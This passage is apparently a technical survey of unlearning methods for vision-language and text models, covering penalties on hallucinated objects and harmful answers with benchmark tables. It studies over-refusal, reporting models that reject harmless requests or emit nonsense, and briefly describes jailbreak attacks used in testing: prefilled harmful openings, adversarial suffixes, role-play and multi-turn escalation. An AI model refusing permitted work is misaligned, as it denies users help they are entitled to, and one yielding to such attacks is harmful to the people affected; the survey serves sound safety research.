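| Model | CHAIR | Invented object, human check | POPE F1 | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.9% → 38.9% | 69% → 45% | 81.0 → 82.3 | 86.7 → 87.5 |
| LLaVA | 52.8% → 41.9% | 42% → 24% | 85.3 → 85.9 | 93.7 → 93.5 |
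| mPLUG-Owl | 71.1% → 40.5% | 60% → 46% | 88.5 → 90.7 | 91.1 → 90.0 |
| ShareGPT4V | 46.8% → 36.9% | 31% → 14% | 87.8 → 88.1 | 89.6 → 91.1 |

Informativeness, GPT-4's rating of how much of the image a caption covers, hardly changed, so the models did not avoid errors simply by mentioning less. LLaVA's scores on general benchmarks also stayed about the same, with GQA going from 63.0 to 63.2 and ScienceQA from 66.9 to 66.4.

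However, the method only slightly improved two models that other researchers had already trained against hallucination. On LLaVA-RLHF, CHAIR fell only from 60.2% to 59.7%, although that model had more room for improvement than the original LLaVA. On LRV, it fell from 39.4% to 37.3%.

### Fewer invented objects, but unreadable text

Xing and colleagues removed parts of EFUF in experiments on MiniGPT-4. BLEU-1 measures word overlap with human-written captions. The fluency score comes from GPT-2's predictions of the text, and lower is better.

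| Version | CHAIR | Human check | BLEU-1 | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 69% | 43.8 | 0.134 |
| Whole responses, good and bad | 42.4% | 56% | 44.2 | 0.120 |
| Clauses, without sentence loss | 36.1% | 39% | 47.3 | 0.170 |
| Sentence loss only | 44.1% | 58% | 43.6 | 0.120 |
| Full EFUF | 38.9% | 45% | 45.6 | 0.121 |

Without the sentence loss, the model invented the fewest objects, but Xing and colleagues found its text largely unreadable, with much of it consisting of disconnected fragments. Neither BLEU-1 nor GPT-4's informativeness rating reflected this. That version had the best BLEU-1 score in the table, and its informativeness was 87.2, compared with 86.7 before training. A paper that reported only CHAIR, BLEU and informativeness would have presented it as the best model.

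Penalising individual clauses reduced invented objects more than penalising whole responses, but it did not keep the model fluent. The version that penalised whole responses remained fluent, probably because it also trained on complete good responses. The clause version trained only on clauses and ignored the text after them. Including complete text in the retain loss seems to have mattered more for fluency than narrowing the penalty.

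Small changes to the weights had large effects. On ShareGPT4V, raising the weight of the negative loss from 0.3 to 0.4 cut CHAIR from 36.9% to 21.0%, but it also worsened the fluency score from 0.154 to 0.243 and made the model less able to write long, informative sentences. Raising the weight of the sentence loss from 0.2 to 0.3 instead increased CHAIR to 39.4%. Developers therefore have to tune the two weights together, using a measure of fluency.

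### Individual words

A more targeted method penalises only the words that carry the unwanted content. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Forget the Token and Pixel* on a related task, making a model stop recognising a particular person, character or artistic style. The responses they wanted to suppress were true, but as with wrong answers, penalising every word would also penalise the harmless ones.

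One training sentence was "The main person depicted in this picture is President Donald Trump". Gradient ascent on the whole sentence lowered the log-probability of every word, including "The" and "main". Gradient ascent has no minimum, so nothing in the loss stopped this decline. When asked who was in the picture, the trained model wrote "The The The The The".

Li and colleagues instead applied gradient ascent only to the name's tokens and the ordinary loss to the rest of the sentence. This ordinary loss acts as the retain loss, so the method needs no separate set of harmless examples. Each training run used one image and ten steps. Names that split into more tokens needed more steps.

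The table shows results for making four models forget Donald Trump. The forgetting score measures how often the model fails to identify him in new images. General ability is the score on MM-Vet, and variety measures how many different words the model uses. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Method | Forgetting | General ability | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Gradient ascent | 36.3 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
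| LLaVA-7B | Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 33.0 | 25.7 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-7B | Name tokens only | 95.3 | 27.4 | 97.4 |
| LLaVA-13B | Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 29.5 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-13B | Name tokens only | 87.4 | 29.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen-VL | Gradient ascent | 12.0 | 17.6 | 95.9 |
| Qwen-VL | Name tokens only | 94.0 | 27.4 | 97.4 |
| Phi-3 | Gradient ascent | 82.0 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Phi-3 | Name tokens only | 96.0 | 28.7 | 97.8 |

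Ordinary gradient ascent destroyed the smaller LLaVA and Phi-3. The larger LLaVA kept its general ability but forgot little of what it was meant to forget. Adding a conventional retain loss restored most of the smaller LLaVA's general ability, but its vocabulary stayed narrow and it forgot no better than before. Penalising only the name did much better on forgetting and variety of vocabulary, and slightly better on general ability.

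The comparison changes two things at once, since the new method both removes the penalty from ordinary words and trains the model to keep them. A version that only removed the penalty would show which change matters more.

The method also leaves a gap in the sentence that the model has to fill. After training, the model described Donald Trump as "President Obama". In another case it stopped recognising a Schnauzer and called it a large black furry creature. Li and colleagues present the model's ability to make up an answer as an advantage, because the text stays fluent without a prepared replacement. It is a defect for someone trying to correct false statements, because the model may replace one wrong object with another.

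### Finding the important words with unrelated images

Someone has to mark the name before a method can penalise it. For text-only models, researchers have tried to select the words automatically. *Unlearning What Matters* compares the model's predictions with and without access to the text to forget, and *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) compares two assistant models trained on different parts of the data. With a VLM, a simpler option is to change the image.

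In *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) take this approach to make a model forget private facts about people in photographs. Suppose the answer to forget is that a person was born in Copenhagen. They give a frozen copy of the model the same question and answer, but with photographs of five unrelated people, and average its predictions for each token. Words such as "person" and "born" remain predictable whoever is in the photograph, but the start of "Copenhagen" does not, because it depends on the person. The end of the name, "hagen", is predictable from "Copen", so it counts as an ordinary token.

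The method, ViKeR, combines gradient ascent on the answer with a second loss that pulls the model's predictions towards these averages. If R is the average probability of a token and λ is the weight of the second loss, the push against the answer's token is

1 − λR

times the push from gradient ascent alone. With λ = 0.5, a token that is certain for any photograph gets half the usual push, and a token with an average probability of 0.1 gets 95% of it. The second loss also raises other tokens in proportion to their average probability, which gives the model plausible alternatives. This is a soft form of selection. It weakens the penalty on ordinary words but does not remove it.

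Cai and colleagues tested the method with LLaVA-7B on a dataset of invented people. When the model had to forget 15% of them, gradient ascent reduced every score to zero or nearly zero. The table compares the methods on questions about people the model should still remember. Readability is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is not gibberish, and similarity measures overlap with the correct answers.

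| Method | Readability | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | not reported | 50.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| NPO | 51.4% | 11.3% |
| ViKeR | 94.6% | 52.7% |

Fluency was easier to repair than knowledge of people outside the forget set. When the model had to forget 10% of the people, ViKeR's text was just as readable, but its similarity score was only 32.4%, compared with 49.7% before forgetting. On a second dataset, CLEAR, the model correctly named only 4.2% of the people it should have remembered. The other methods managed 0.8% or less, even though two of them also wrote readable text.

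### Changing only the output layer

Another way to limit the damage is to restrict which parameters can change. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues proposed Obliviate, which updates only the output layer. This last part of the backbone turns the final vector into a score for each token.

They started with a test called POPEv2, which uses 500 photographs from COCO's training set, a common source of training images for VLMs. In each photograph, they covered an object with a black patch and asked the model whether that object was in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" only 49% of the time. Larger models were not always better. In the Qwen2-VL family, the 2-billion-parameter model was right 94.2% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter model 64.2% of the time.

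To find the source of these errors, they trained small classifiers, or probes, to detect a dog from LLaVA-1.5's internal vectors. On images with the dog covered, a probe on the last layer before the output was right 94.9% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the model's own answers. They concluded that the model has the information but the output layer fails to use it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the probes averaged the vectors from many positions while the output layer reads only the last one, so some of the information may never have reached it.

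Obliviate uses the model's own mistakes as the bad responses. The model writes new descriptions of images from its training data, and a program compares the objects named in them with those in the original captions. The original captions contain almost no invented objects, so the model must have learned to invent them despite good examples.

The program then extracts the phrase leading up to and including each invented object, such as "The room also contains a clock". It also splits the text at every correctly named object, to avoid penalising true content. Li and colleagues considered penalising only the object's name, as in the work on forgetting people, but argued that a phrase such as "the room also contains a" leads the model to invent something. Penalising the whole phrase may teach the model to stop, whereas penalising only "clock" might lead it to invent a different object.

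Training combines gradient ascent on these phrases with the ordinary loss on correct captions and other examples, and changes about 2% of the parameters. The table gives results before and after training for seven models. The post-training figures for visible objects are derived from other figures in the paper, which does not report them directly.

| Model | "No" when the object is covered | "Yes" when it is visible | Captions with an invented object |
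|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% → 84.2% | 95.4% → 82.0% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.0% → 77.4% | 94.4% → 83.8% | 44.7% → 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2% → 80.0% | 92.8% → 85.8% | 17.7% → 16.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 65.8% → 70.4% | 94.4% → 91.6% | 19.7% → 19.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% → 91.6% | 88.4% → 92.2% | 18.0% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8% → 90.4% | 96.2% → 92.2% | 15.7% → 15.3% |
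| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% → 90.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% | 15.4% → 15.2% |

Six of the seven models became better at noticing that an object was missing but worse at confirming that one was there. Part of the improvement is therefore a general shift from answering "yes" to answering "no". The six models still improved overall, because the gain was larger than the loss in every case.

The results for captions depend heavily on the model. Obliviate removed about a quarter of the faulty captions from the two LLaVA-1.5 models but almost none from the larger Qwen2-VL models. The newer models trained on only 2,000 faulty captions, compared with 12,000 for LLaVA-1.5. That explains only part of the difference, since LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 46.7% to 38.0% when trained on just 2,000. The newer models also made fewer mistakes before training, and the remaining ones may be harder to remove. Success on LLaVA-1.5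 is therefore weak evidence that a method will improve a current model's captions.

### Other kinds of error

Li and colleagues also tested Obliviate on errors it had not trained on. On the MME benchmark, LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved in counting (115 to 121.7), position (125 to 141.7), colour (115 to 153.3) and reading text (92.5 to 152.5). The 13B version improved in three of these but got worse at colour, from 155 to 141.7. On ROPE, which asks about several objects at once, both models gained less than one point.

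MME uses yes/no questions, so a model that says "yes" too often can improve all of its MME results by saying "no" more often. This makes the results harder to interpret, though they look impressive for a method that penalises invented objects in captions. On MMHal-Bench, which avoids this problem by having GPT-4 judge written answers, the share of answers with a false statement fell from 59% to 55% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 34% to 32% for Qwen2-VL-72B. The benefit seems to extend beyond invented objects, but it is modest when the model has to write its own answer.

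### How much to change

Restricting training to the output layer helped. When Li and colleagues trained all of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, its F1 score on POPEv2 fell from 81.9 to 80.4. With LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters throughout the model, the score fell to 77.6. Obliviate raised it from 81.9 to 83.4 in less than half the training time. LoRA trained fewer parameters than Obliviate, so the location of the trained parameters must matter as well as their number.

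The penalty's weight still had to be chosen carefully. The preprint *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports tests of three weights on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Before training, 46.7% of captions contained an invented object. A weight of 0.01 reduced this to 43.0% and 0.02 reduced it to 38.0%, but 0.05 raised it to 49.8%, and the model sometimes repeated itself. In EFUF, too strong a penalty also damaged the text, but it still reduced invented objects.

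### The penalty and the losses around it

Training on good text can lower a hallucination score without any penalty, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) repeated EFUF on LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested its parts separately. The paper's method, SARE, uses the same three losses but calculates the penalty after a small change to the parameters that makes invented objects more likely. This is meant to stop the errors from returning after further training.

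| Version | CHAIR | Human check | POPE F1 | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 42% | 85.3 | 0.139 |
| Clauses, without sentence loss | 46.1% | 44% | 80.0 | 0.143 |
| Sentence loss only | 37.8% | 40% | 70.0 | 0.087 |
| EFUF | 41.8% | 24% | 85.9 | 0.113 |
| SARE | 34.4% | 21% | 86.7 | 0.101 |

The sentence loss alone scored better than EFUF on CHAIR, but the human check found almost as many faulty captions as before, and POPE dropped by 15 points. Fang and colleagues explain that the model had started to write safe, generic text that depended less on the image. In the human check, neither part did much on its own, but together they cut the share of faulty captions from 42% to 24%. Xing and colleagues had already published the same two figures for LLaVA, so these may not be new measurements.

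With MiniGPT-4, by contrast, the clause losses produced most of the improvement, and the sentence loss alone barely changed CHAIR or POPE. Each part's contribution seems to depend on the model, so an ablation on one model does not establish it for others. Neither experiment completely isolates the penalty, because the version without the sentence loss still trains the model on clauses about real objects.

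The ViKeR ablation separates the two effects more clearly. Cai and colleagues ran it on the task of forgetting 10% of the people. A model that had never seen those people answered 25.2% of the multiple-choice questions about them correctly, so a score near that indicates successful forgetting. The other two columns concern the people the model being tested should still remember.

| Version | Correct answers about people to forget | Readability | Similarity |
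|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 25.3% | 81.3% | 20.6% |
| Added loss only | 44.9% | 87.3% | 41.8% |
| Both, with the original image | 26.7% | 90.1% | 28.2% |
| Both, with unrelated images | 30.4% | 94.6% | 32.4% |

Without the penalty, the model kept far more of what it should have forgotten. Without the added loss, it forgot but also lost fluency and other knowledge. The third row replaces the unrelated photographs with the original one, so the added loss only holds the model near its earlier predictions. Holding it there accounts for about two thirds of the gain in readability over the penalty alone, and the method for finding the important words accounts for the rest.

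The penalty has an effect that training on good text does not reproduce. It moved wrong answers down the VisDial rankings, suppressed private facts in ViKeR and, at least on MiniGPT-4, removed invented objects that the sentence loss had left. But fluency depends mostly on the losses added to the penalty, although choosing the right words to penalise reduces the damage those losses have to repair.

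A penalty may also be unnecessary. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) marks invented phrases in the training data and gives their words a weight of zero, so that training neither raises nor lowers their probability directly. The model learns to produce the markers, and a program can use them to detect a doubtful phrase and have the model try again. A fair test of any penalty would include a version trained on the same good text with the bad words ignored. Obliviate's experiments come close, but their lowest reported penalty weight is 0.01, not zero, so they do not show how much of its improvement comes from ordinary training.

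## Penalising harmful answers and what the model says instead

Penalising a harmful answer does not teach the model what to say instead. If the model has not learned to refuse, suppressing one dangerous recipe may leave another as its most likely answer. If training suppresses that one too, the model may produce only meaningless text. Researchers therefore usually train the model to give a replacement response to harmful requests and add a retain loss to preserve its answers to harmless ones. Most methods bring the harmful-answer rate close to zero, so they differ mainly in what the model writes instead and how well it still answers other questions.

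### Gradient ascent with a replacement response

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) described the basic method for text-only models. They assumed that developers have only harmful examples, which are cheap to collect from user reports, and cannot pay people to write good answers. They argued that the best result such developers can expect is meaningless text, and that this is still better than a harmful answer.

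Their training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- gradient ascent on the harmful answer;
- the ordinary loss on the same harmful request paired with random answers to unrelated harmless questions, which serve as the replacement;
- a retain loss that measures how far the model's predictions on harmless questions have moved from those of the original model. The measure is the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.

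Yao and colleagues first tried gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, a small language model. After about 200 batches of examples, the prediction loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. It stopped giving them only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. The loss depends on the probability of particular answers, so it can become very high while other harmful answers remain likely.

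KL divergence worked best as the retain loss, while the ordinary prediction loss on harmless data did not preserve normal answers well. The harmless examples also had to have the same format as the harmful ones. If all the harmful examples are questions and all the harmless ones are book passages, the model can learn to write nonsense whenever it sees a question.

The table shows results on 200 harmful requests kept out of training. Variety is the share of distinct tokens in the replies to those requests. Quality is a reward model's score for answers to ordinary questions, and higher is better. All the trained versions include the retain loss.

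| Model | Training | Harmful-answer rate | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | None | 53% | 0.804 | −3.60 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gradient ascent | 3% | 0.101 | −3.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | With random answers | 7% | 0.818 | −2.98 |
| OPT-1.3B | With a fixed refusal | 3% | 0.816 | −3.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 51.5% | 0.358 | −3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gradient ascent | 1% | 0.955 | −4.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | With random answers | 3% | 0.167 | −3.44 |

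Adding random answers improved the quality of replies to ordinary questions for both models and for a third, OPT-2.7B. Yao and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict grammatical text helps it stay coherent. But adding random answers did not reliably produce readable replies to harmful requests. On Llama 2 and OPT-2.7B, most of the output was a single repeated character.

The fixed refusal was "I can't assist it." The paper tested it only on OPT-1.3B, where it led to as few harmful answers as gradient ascent did, but much more varied text. The paper also points out that a program could detect a nonsensical reply and replace it with a refusal.

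On OPT-1.3B, the method took about 2% of the computing time of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train models towards answers people prefer. RLHF left a harmful-answer rate of 7.5% on the held-out requests, and the faster method matched or beat that rate. The rate does not measure how useful the replies are.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, found a similar trade-off in text-only models of up to 13 billion parameters. Of the existing methods they compared, gradient ascent usually gave the fewest harmful answers but the worst replies to ordinary questions. They proposed training a copy of the model to be harmful, then subtracting the resulting change in parameters from the original model. On Llama 2 7B, this method had a similar harmful-answer rate to gradient ascent and a perplexity about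 50 times lower.

### The SafeEraser data

*SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of training to VLMs. Its dataset has 3,000 images and 28,800 question-answer pairs covering illegal activity, weapons, violence, hate speech, sexual content and privacy. Each of these six categories has ten keywords, and each keyword has 40 harmful images from search engines or an image generator. The remaining 600 images are harmless.

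The pairs form three sets of 9,600:

- The harmful set combines harmful images with requests such as how to make the item shown. People wrote the first questions, GPT-4o rephrased them, and LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the answers. People then checked that the answers were harmful.
- The retain set contains harmless questions about the same subjects and images, such as what a person in the picture is wearing.
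- The Prompt Decouple set combines questions from the harmful set with harmless images.

The original LLaVA generated the answers in the retain and Prompt Decouple sets, so training on them keeps the model's behaviour close to the original's.

The questions usually refer to something in the image without naming it. A request for the steps to make "this item" is dangerous if the photograph shows a bomb and harmless if it shows a chair, so a model has to use the image to decide whether to answer.

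Chen and colleagues split the harmful set into training and test parts, but the paper does not give the proportions. The set has four pairs for every harmful image and many rewordings of the same requests, so a test pair may closely resemble a training pair.

### Four methods on LLaVA-1.5

They fine-tuned the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 for seven passes through the data, using LoRA. They compared four methods:

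- gradient ascent on the harmful answers, with no other loss;
- gradient difference, which adds the ordinary loss on the retain set;
- KL minimisation, which adds a KL retain loss instead;
- refusal training, which applies the ordinary loss to refusals drawn at random from a prepared list and to the retain set.

The paper calls the last method "preference optimisation", but it is not DPO. It does not use pairs of good and bad answers or directly penalise the harmful ones.

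GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it began with a refusal. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Retained answers" is GPT-4o's rating, out of 100, of answers to retain-set questions. General ability is an average over standard benchmarks.

| Training | Harmful, training pairs | Harmful, held-out pairs | Refused, held-out pairs | Retained answers | General ability |
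|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.5% | 10.4% | not reported | 64.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| Gradient difference | 2.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 85.0 | 26.1 |
| KL minimisation | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 78.6 | 37.7 |
| Refusal training | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100.0% | 85.4 | 63.7 |

Every method almost eliminated harmful answers on both training and held-out pairs, and most did so after two passes through the data. But models trained with the three gradient ascent methods never refused a held-out request. According to Chen and colleagues, these models gave meaningless answers to harmful questions. Refusal training made the model refuse every time and lowered its general ability by less than one point.

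The larger model showed the same pattern. Its general ability fell from 67.0 to 15.4 under gradient ascent, 31.1 under gradient difference and 56.0 under KL minimisation, but only to 65.0 under refusal training.

Gradient difference and KL minimisation worked less well on hate speech than the averages suggest. Before training, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 44.5% of the hate speech training pairs. Both methods lowered this rate only to about 16%, although they reduced every other category to nearly zero. Refusal training reduced the hate speech rate to zero as well.

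### What the retain loss protects

After training with gradient difference, the model kept a high rating on retain-set questions but lost more than half of its general ability. Question format may explain the difference. On the open-ended MM-Vet, the model scored 21.3, almost the same as the 21.0 it scored after refusal training. It scored zero on the multiple-choice ScienceQA and the English version of MMBench, compared with 67.7 and 63.7 after refusal training.

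The retain set contains open questions with written answers, so the retain loss may have preserved the model's performance on that format but not on others. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the format of the harmless data matters. Refusal training used the same retain set but preserved the model's multiple-choice scores, presumably because it did less damage to begin with. It still lowered the model's MM-Vet score, which had been 27.5 before training.

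The reported averages for general ability are hard to reproduce. A plain average of the paper's eight scores for the smaller model is 59.1 before training, 6.5 after gradient ascent and 58.3 after refusal training. The methods still rank in the same order as in the reported averages. After gradient ascent, the only score above 2 was 50.5 on POPE, which is about what guessing would give on its yes/no questions.

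### Refusals and nonsense on harmless questions

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on questions from the harmful set paired with harmless images. The resulting "safe answer refusal rate" was 100% for all four methods on the smaller model and at least 98.6% on the larger one, which they describe as over-refusal.

The model trained with gradient ascent refused 0% of harmful requests but apparently refused 100% of harmless ones. The figures differ because the GPT-4o judge was instructed to score the two kinds of request differently. It checked whether replies to harmful requests began with a refusal. When the request was harmless, it judged whether the reply was "normal and meaningful", and counted both refusals and nonsense as failures.

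The 100% figure is therefore a rate of failed answers. For gradient ascent, the failures were almost certainly nonsense. Gradient difference and KL minimisation also gave no refusals to harmful requests, so most of their failures were probably nonsense too. Only refusal training clearly shows over-refusal in the usual sense.

What a model says instead of a harmful answer matters for later comparisons because researchers still use refusal rates to measure success. A 2026 survey, *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, uses the refusal rate on harmful requests to measure how well a model has forgotten unsafe content. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) applies gradient ascent to the harmful answers of text models and scores the models by the share of outputs containing refusal words. By that measure, Chen and colleagues' gradient-ascent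 model would score zero even though it gave no harmful answers.

### The Prompt Decouple loss

The whole question, rather than a single word, seems to have triggered the models' over-caution. During training, the questions in the harmful set always came with a harmful image and a penalty or a refusal, so the models could reduce the loss by reacting to the question and ignoring the image. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to avoid the questions without really forgetting the harmful knowledge.

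Their remedy, the Prompt Decouple loss, is the ordinary loss on the Prompt Decouple set. The model now sees the same question with a harmful image in one example and with a harmless image and a normal answer in another, so the question alone no longer determines the response. With gradient difference, the total loss is

−α × (prediction loss on harmful answers) + β × (retain loss) + γ × (Prompt Decouple loss)

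where α, β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The table shows how adding the new loss changed the results for the smaller model.

| Training | Failed answers to harmless pairs | General ability | Harmful answers, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100.0% → 28.5% | 15.3 → 28.2 | 0.0% → 1.5% |
| Gradient difference | 100.0% → 28.0% | 26.1 → 50.7 | 1.6% → 0.5% |
| KL minimisation | 100.0% → 28.9% | 37.7 → 58.3 | 1.2% → 2.8% |
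| Refusal training | 100.0% → 30.3% | 63.7 → 64.4 | 0.1% → 0.2% |

The content of the added examples seems to matter more than their number, because each set of harmless examples protected mainly the kind of question it contained. Gradient difference had 9,600 retain pairs and failed on every harmless pair in this test. Gradient ascent with the Prompt Decouple loss had no retain set, only the 9,600 pairs that reused the harmful set's questions, and it failed on 28.5% of the harmless pairs. But its rating on retain-set questions was only 2.0 out of 100.

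The paper does not describe a separate test split for the Prompt Decouple set, so the models may have trained on the same harmless pairs later used to measure their failures. If so, the failure rate on new pairs could be higher.

The abstract reports a 79.5% decrease in the failure rate, but the results do not support that figure. Across the two model sizes and four methods, the decrease ranges from 66.3 to 72.7 percentage points and averages 70.4. The relative decreases are almost the same, because every rate started at or near 100%. Only some individual categories improved by more than 79.5%.

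The remaining failures vary widely by category. After refusal training with the new loss, the smaller model failed on 4.7% of harmless pairs for sexual content, 14.5% for violence and 60.3% for privacy. Some of these failures may be reasonable refusals. One question in the dataset describes the picture as a violation of privacy and asks how to carry out such an act. Replacing the image does not make that request harmless. Another published example asks for "inappropriate comments" about the people in a picture of a woman running beside a lake. The 30% failure rate may therefore overstate how often the model over-refuses.

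KL minimisation raised the rate of harmful answers about hate speech from 16.2% to 32.6% on training pairs and from 7.3% to 21.1% on held-out pairs. The average across the six categories remained low because the other five stayed close to zero.

### Penalty weight and attacks

Chen and colleagues tested three sets of weights for gradient difference with the Prompt Decouple loss. With a penalty weight of 0.5 and weights of 0.75 on the other two losses, the model scored 48.7 on ScienceQA and failed on 28.0% of harmless pairs. With a penalty weight of 1 and the others at 0.5, the ScienceQA score fell to 31.4 and the failure rate rose to 31.5%. With a penalty weight of 1.5 and the others at 0.25, the model scored zero and failed on every harmless pair. The harmful-answer rate stayed below 2% in all three settings, so the stronger penalty brought no benefit that justified the damage.

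Other tests used disguised requests to try to provoke harmful answers. The disguises included a role-play, a poem, ten harmless examples placed before the request, and the harmful keyword written in an image joined to the original one. Models trained with gradient difference gave harmful answers to 3.3–4.4% of these requests, and adding the Prompt Decouple loss cut this to 0–0.5%. With KL minimisation, adding the loss cut the rate from 3.7–4.9% to 0.2–2.9%.

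Chen and colleagues suggest that the loss helps the model distinguish harmful from harmless knowledge. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because models trained with these methods almost never refused ordinary harmful requests either. A low rate of harmful answers could mean that the model recognised the disguised request, or only that it wrote nonsense again.

### Damage to the projection

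Part of the problem may lie in the projection between the vision encoder and the backbone. Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025), in *SineProject*, found that during this training the projection's output became 1,000 to 10,000 times more uneven in its response to changes in the projection's parameters. The model also became worse at matching images with their captions, which could make it harder to tell a harmful picture from a harmless one.

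Their method freezes each original weight W and trains an added term, sin(ΔW), which changes the weight by at most 1. On LLaVA-1.5, they report a further 8% to 15% reduction in Chen and colleagues' failure rate, with no loss of protection against harmful requests. In their comparison model, they trained the projection directly. Drift inside the projection occurs only if training changes its weights, so freezing it completely would be a simpler way to prevent that part of the damage.

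### Combining a refusal target with a penalty

Chen and colleagues' refusal training worked well without penalising harmful answers, so it is unclear whether a penalty adds anything. *DualOptim+* (2026) did not include methods that penalise harmful answers without specifying a replacement in its safety experiments, because they do not teach a model to refuse. The methods it tested still over-refused, rejecting 28% to 30% of questions on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution.

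*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested the combination on two text-only models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Its method, DOOR, addresses a weakness of refusal training. An attacker may be able to write the first few words of the model's reply, such as "Step 1: Gather". A model that has learned to refuse only at the start of a reply may then continue with the harmful answer.

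DOOR therefore shows the model a harmful request followed by the opening of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point, and trains it to refuse from there. It adds the NPO penalty on the complete harmful answer. If y is the harmful answer, the loss is

−log p(refusal | request, opening of y) + (NPO loss on y)

The first term of the DOOR loss keeps raising the probability of the refusal no matter how unlikely the harmful answer has become, whereas DPO's effect weakens as the harmful answer's probability falls. A separate retain loss on ordinary instructions has a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the DOOR loss.

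Zhao and colleagues used a small training set of 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions. They generated the harmful answers with a copy of each model that they had fine-tuned to be harmful, and the refusals with the original model.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns after the training method give harmful-answer rates under three attacks: a reply that starts with harmful text, a string of characters added to the request (GCG), and a conversation that gradually becomes harmful. HellaSwag tests common-sense reasoning. "Weighted DOOR" puts more weight on words important to a refusal, such as "cannot".

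| Training | Harmful opening | Added string | Long conversation | HellaSwag | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| Refusal training | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| Weighted DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Refusal training used the same cut-off harmful answers as DOOR, so the difference between those two rows shows what the NPO penalty added. Most of the protection against harmful openings came from the refusal target, and the penalty lowered the rate for those openings by only 1.6 points. The penalty helped more against the attack with an added string, but it raised over-refusal by about one point.

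The results for Gemma-2-2B were less consistent. Adding the penalty cut the harmful-answer rate for the added string from 15.6% to 10.6% but hardly changed the rate for harmful openings, which was already 1%. In long conversations, the rate rose from 50.5% to 52.5%. The training data contained no long conversations, which Zhao and colleagues suggest is a reason for the weak protection there.

The extra weight on refusal words improved protection but increased over-refusal on both models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the random cuts left only a harmless opening, so the model learned to switch to a refusal after harmless text. The unweighted method had little effect on over-refusal, and longer training often reduced it. Most of the protection appeared in the first of ten passes through the data. General ability usually dipped and then recovered.

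They also tried plain gradient ascent on the harmful answers. It substantially reduced accuracy on HellaSwag and on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and they advise against using it for safety training.

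## Transfer from training questions to new questions

Developers cannot list every harmful question in advance, so training against bad answers is useful only if the effect carries over to other questions. In the simplest case, the new question has the same form as the training questions, such as a typed question about a photograph, and differs only in subject or wording.

Researchers usually test transfer with held-out questions from the training categories. The SafeEraser models gave almost no harmful answers to such questions, but this is a weak test, because a held-out question may differ from a training question by only a few words. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results that show how misleading the test can be. Its training set has about 93,000 questions about images, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Its own test, HarmEval, has five questions from each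 of 53 categories of harm in the dataset.

After DPO training on 1,000 of these examples, the harmful-answer rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on HarmEval fell from 44.2% to 26.0%. It fell only from 98.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench, a collection of typed harmful requests from other researchers, and from 20.5% to 18.8% on MM-SafetyBench, which combines requests with images. Testing on HarmEval alone would have greatly overstated how well the training carried over.

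### From theft to bomb-making

The strongest evidence for broad transfer comes from text-only models. *Safe Unlearning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, trained two models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. It describes a "ripple effect", in which a model that unlearns the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb.

For each training request, an uncensored model wrote 20 harmful answers, and the researchers kept the five that overlapped least in wording. Their method, Safe Unlearning, combines three losses:

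- an NPO-style penalty on the harmful answers;
- the ordinary loss on one refusal for each request;
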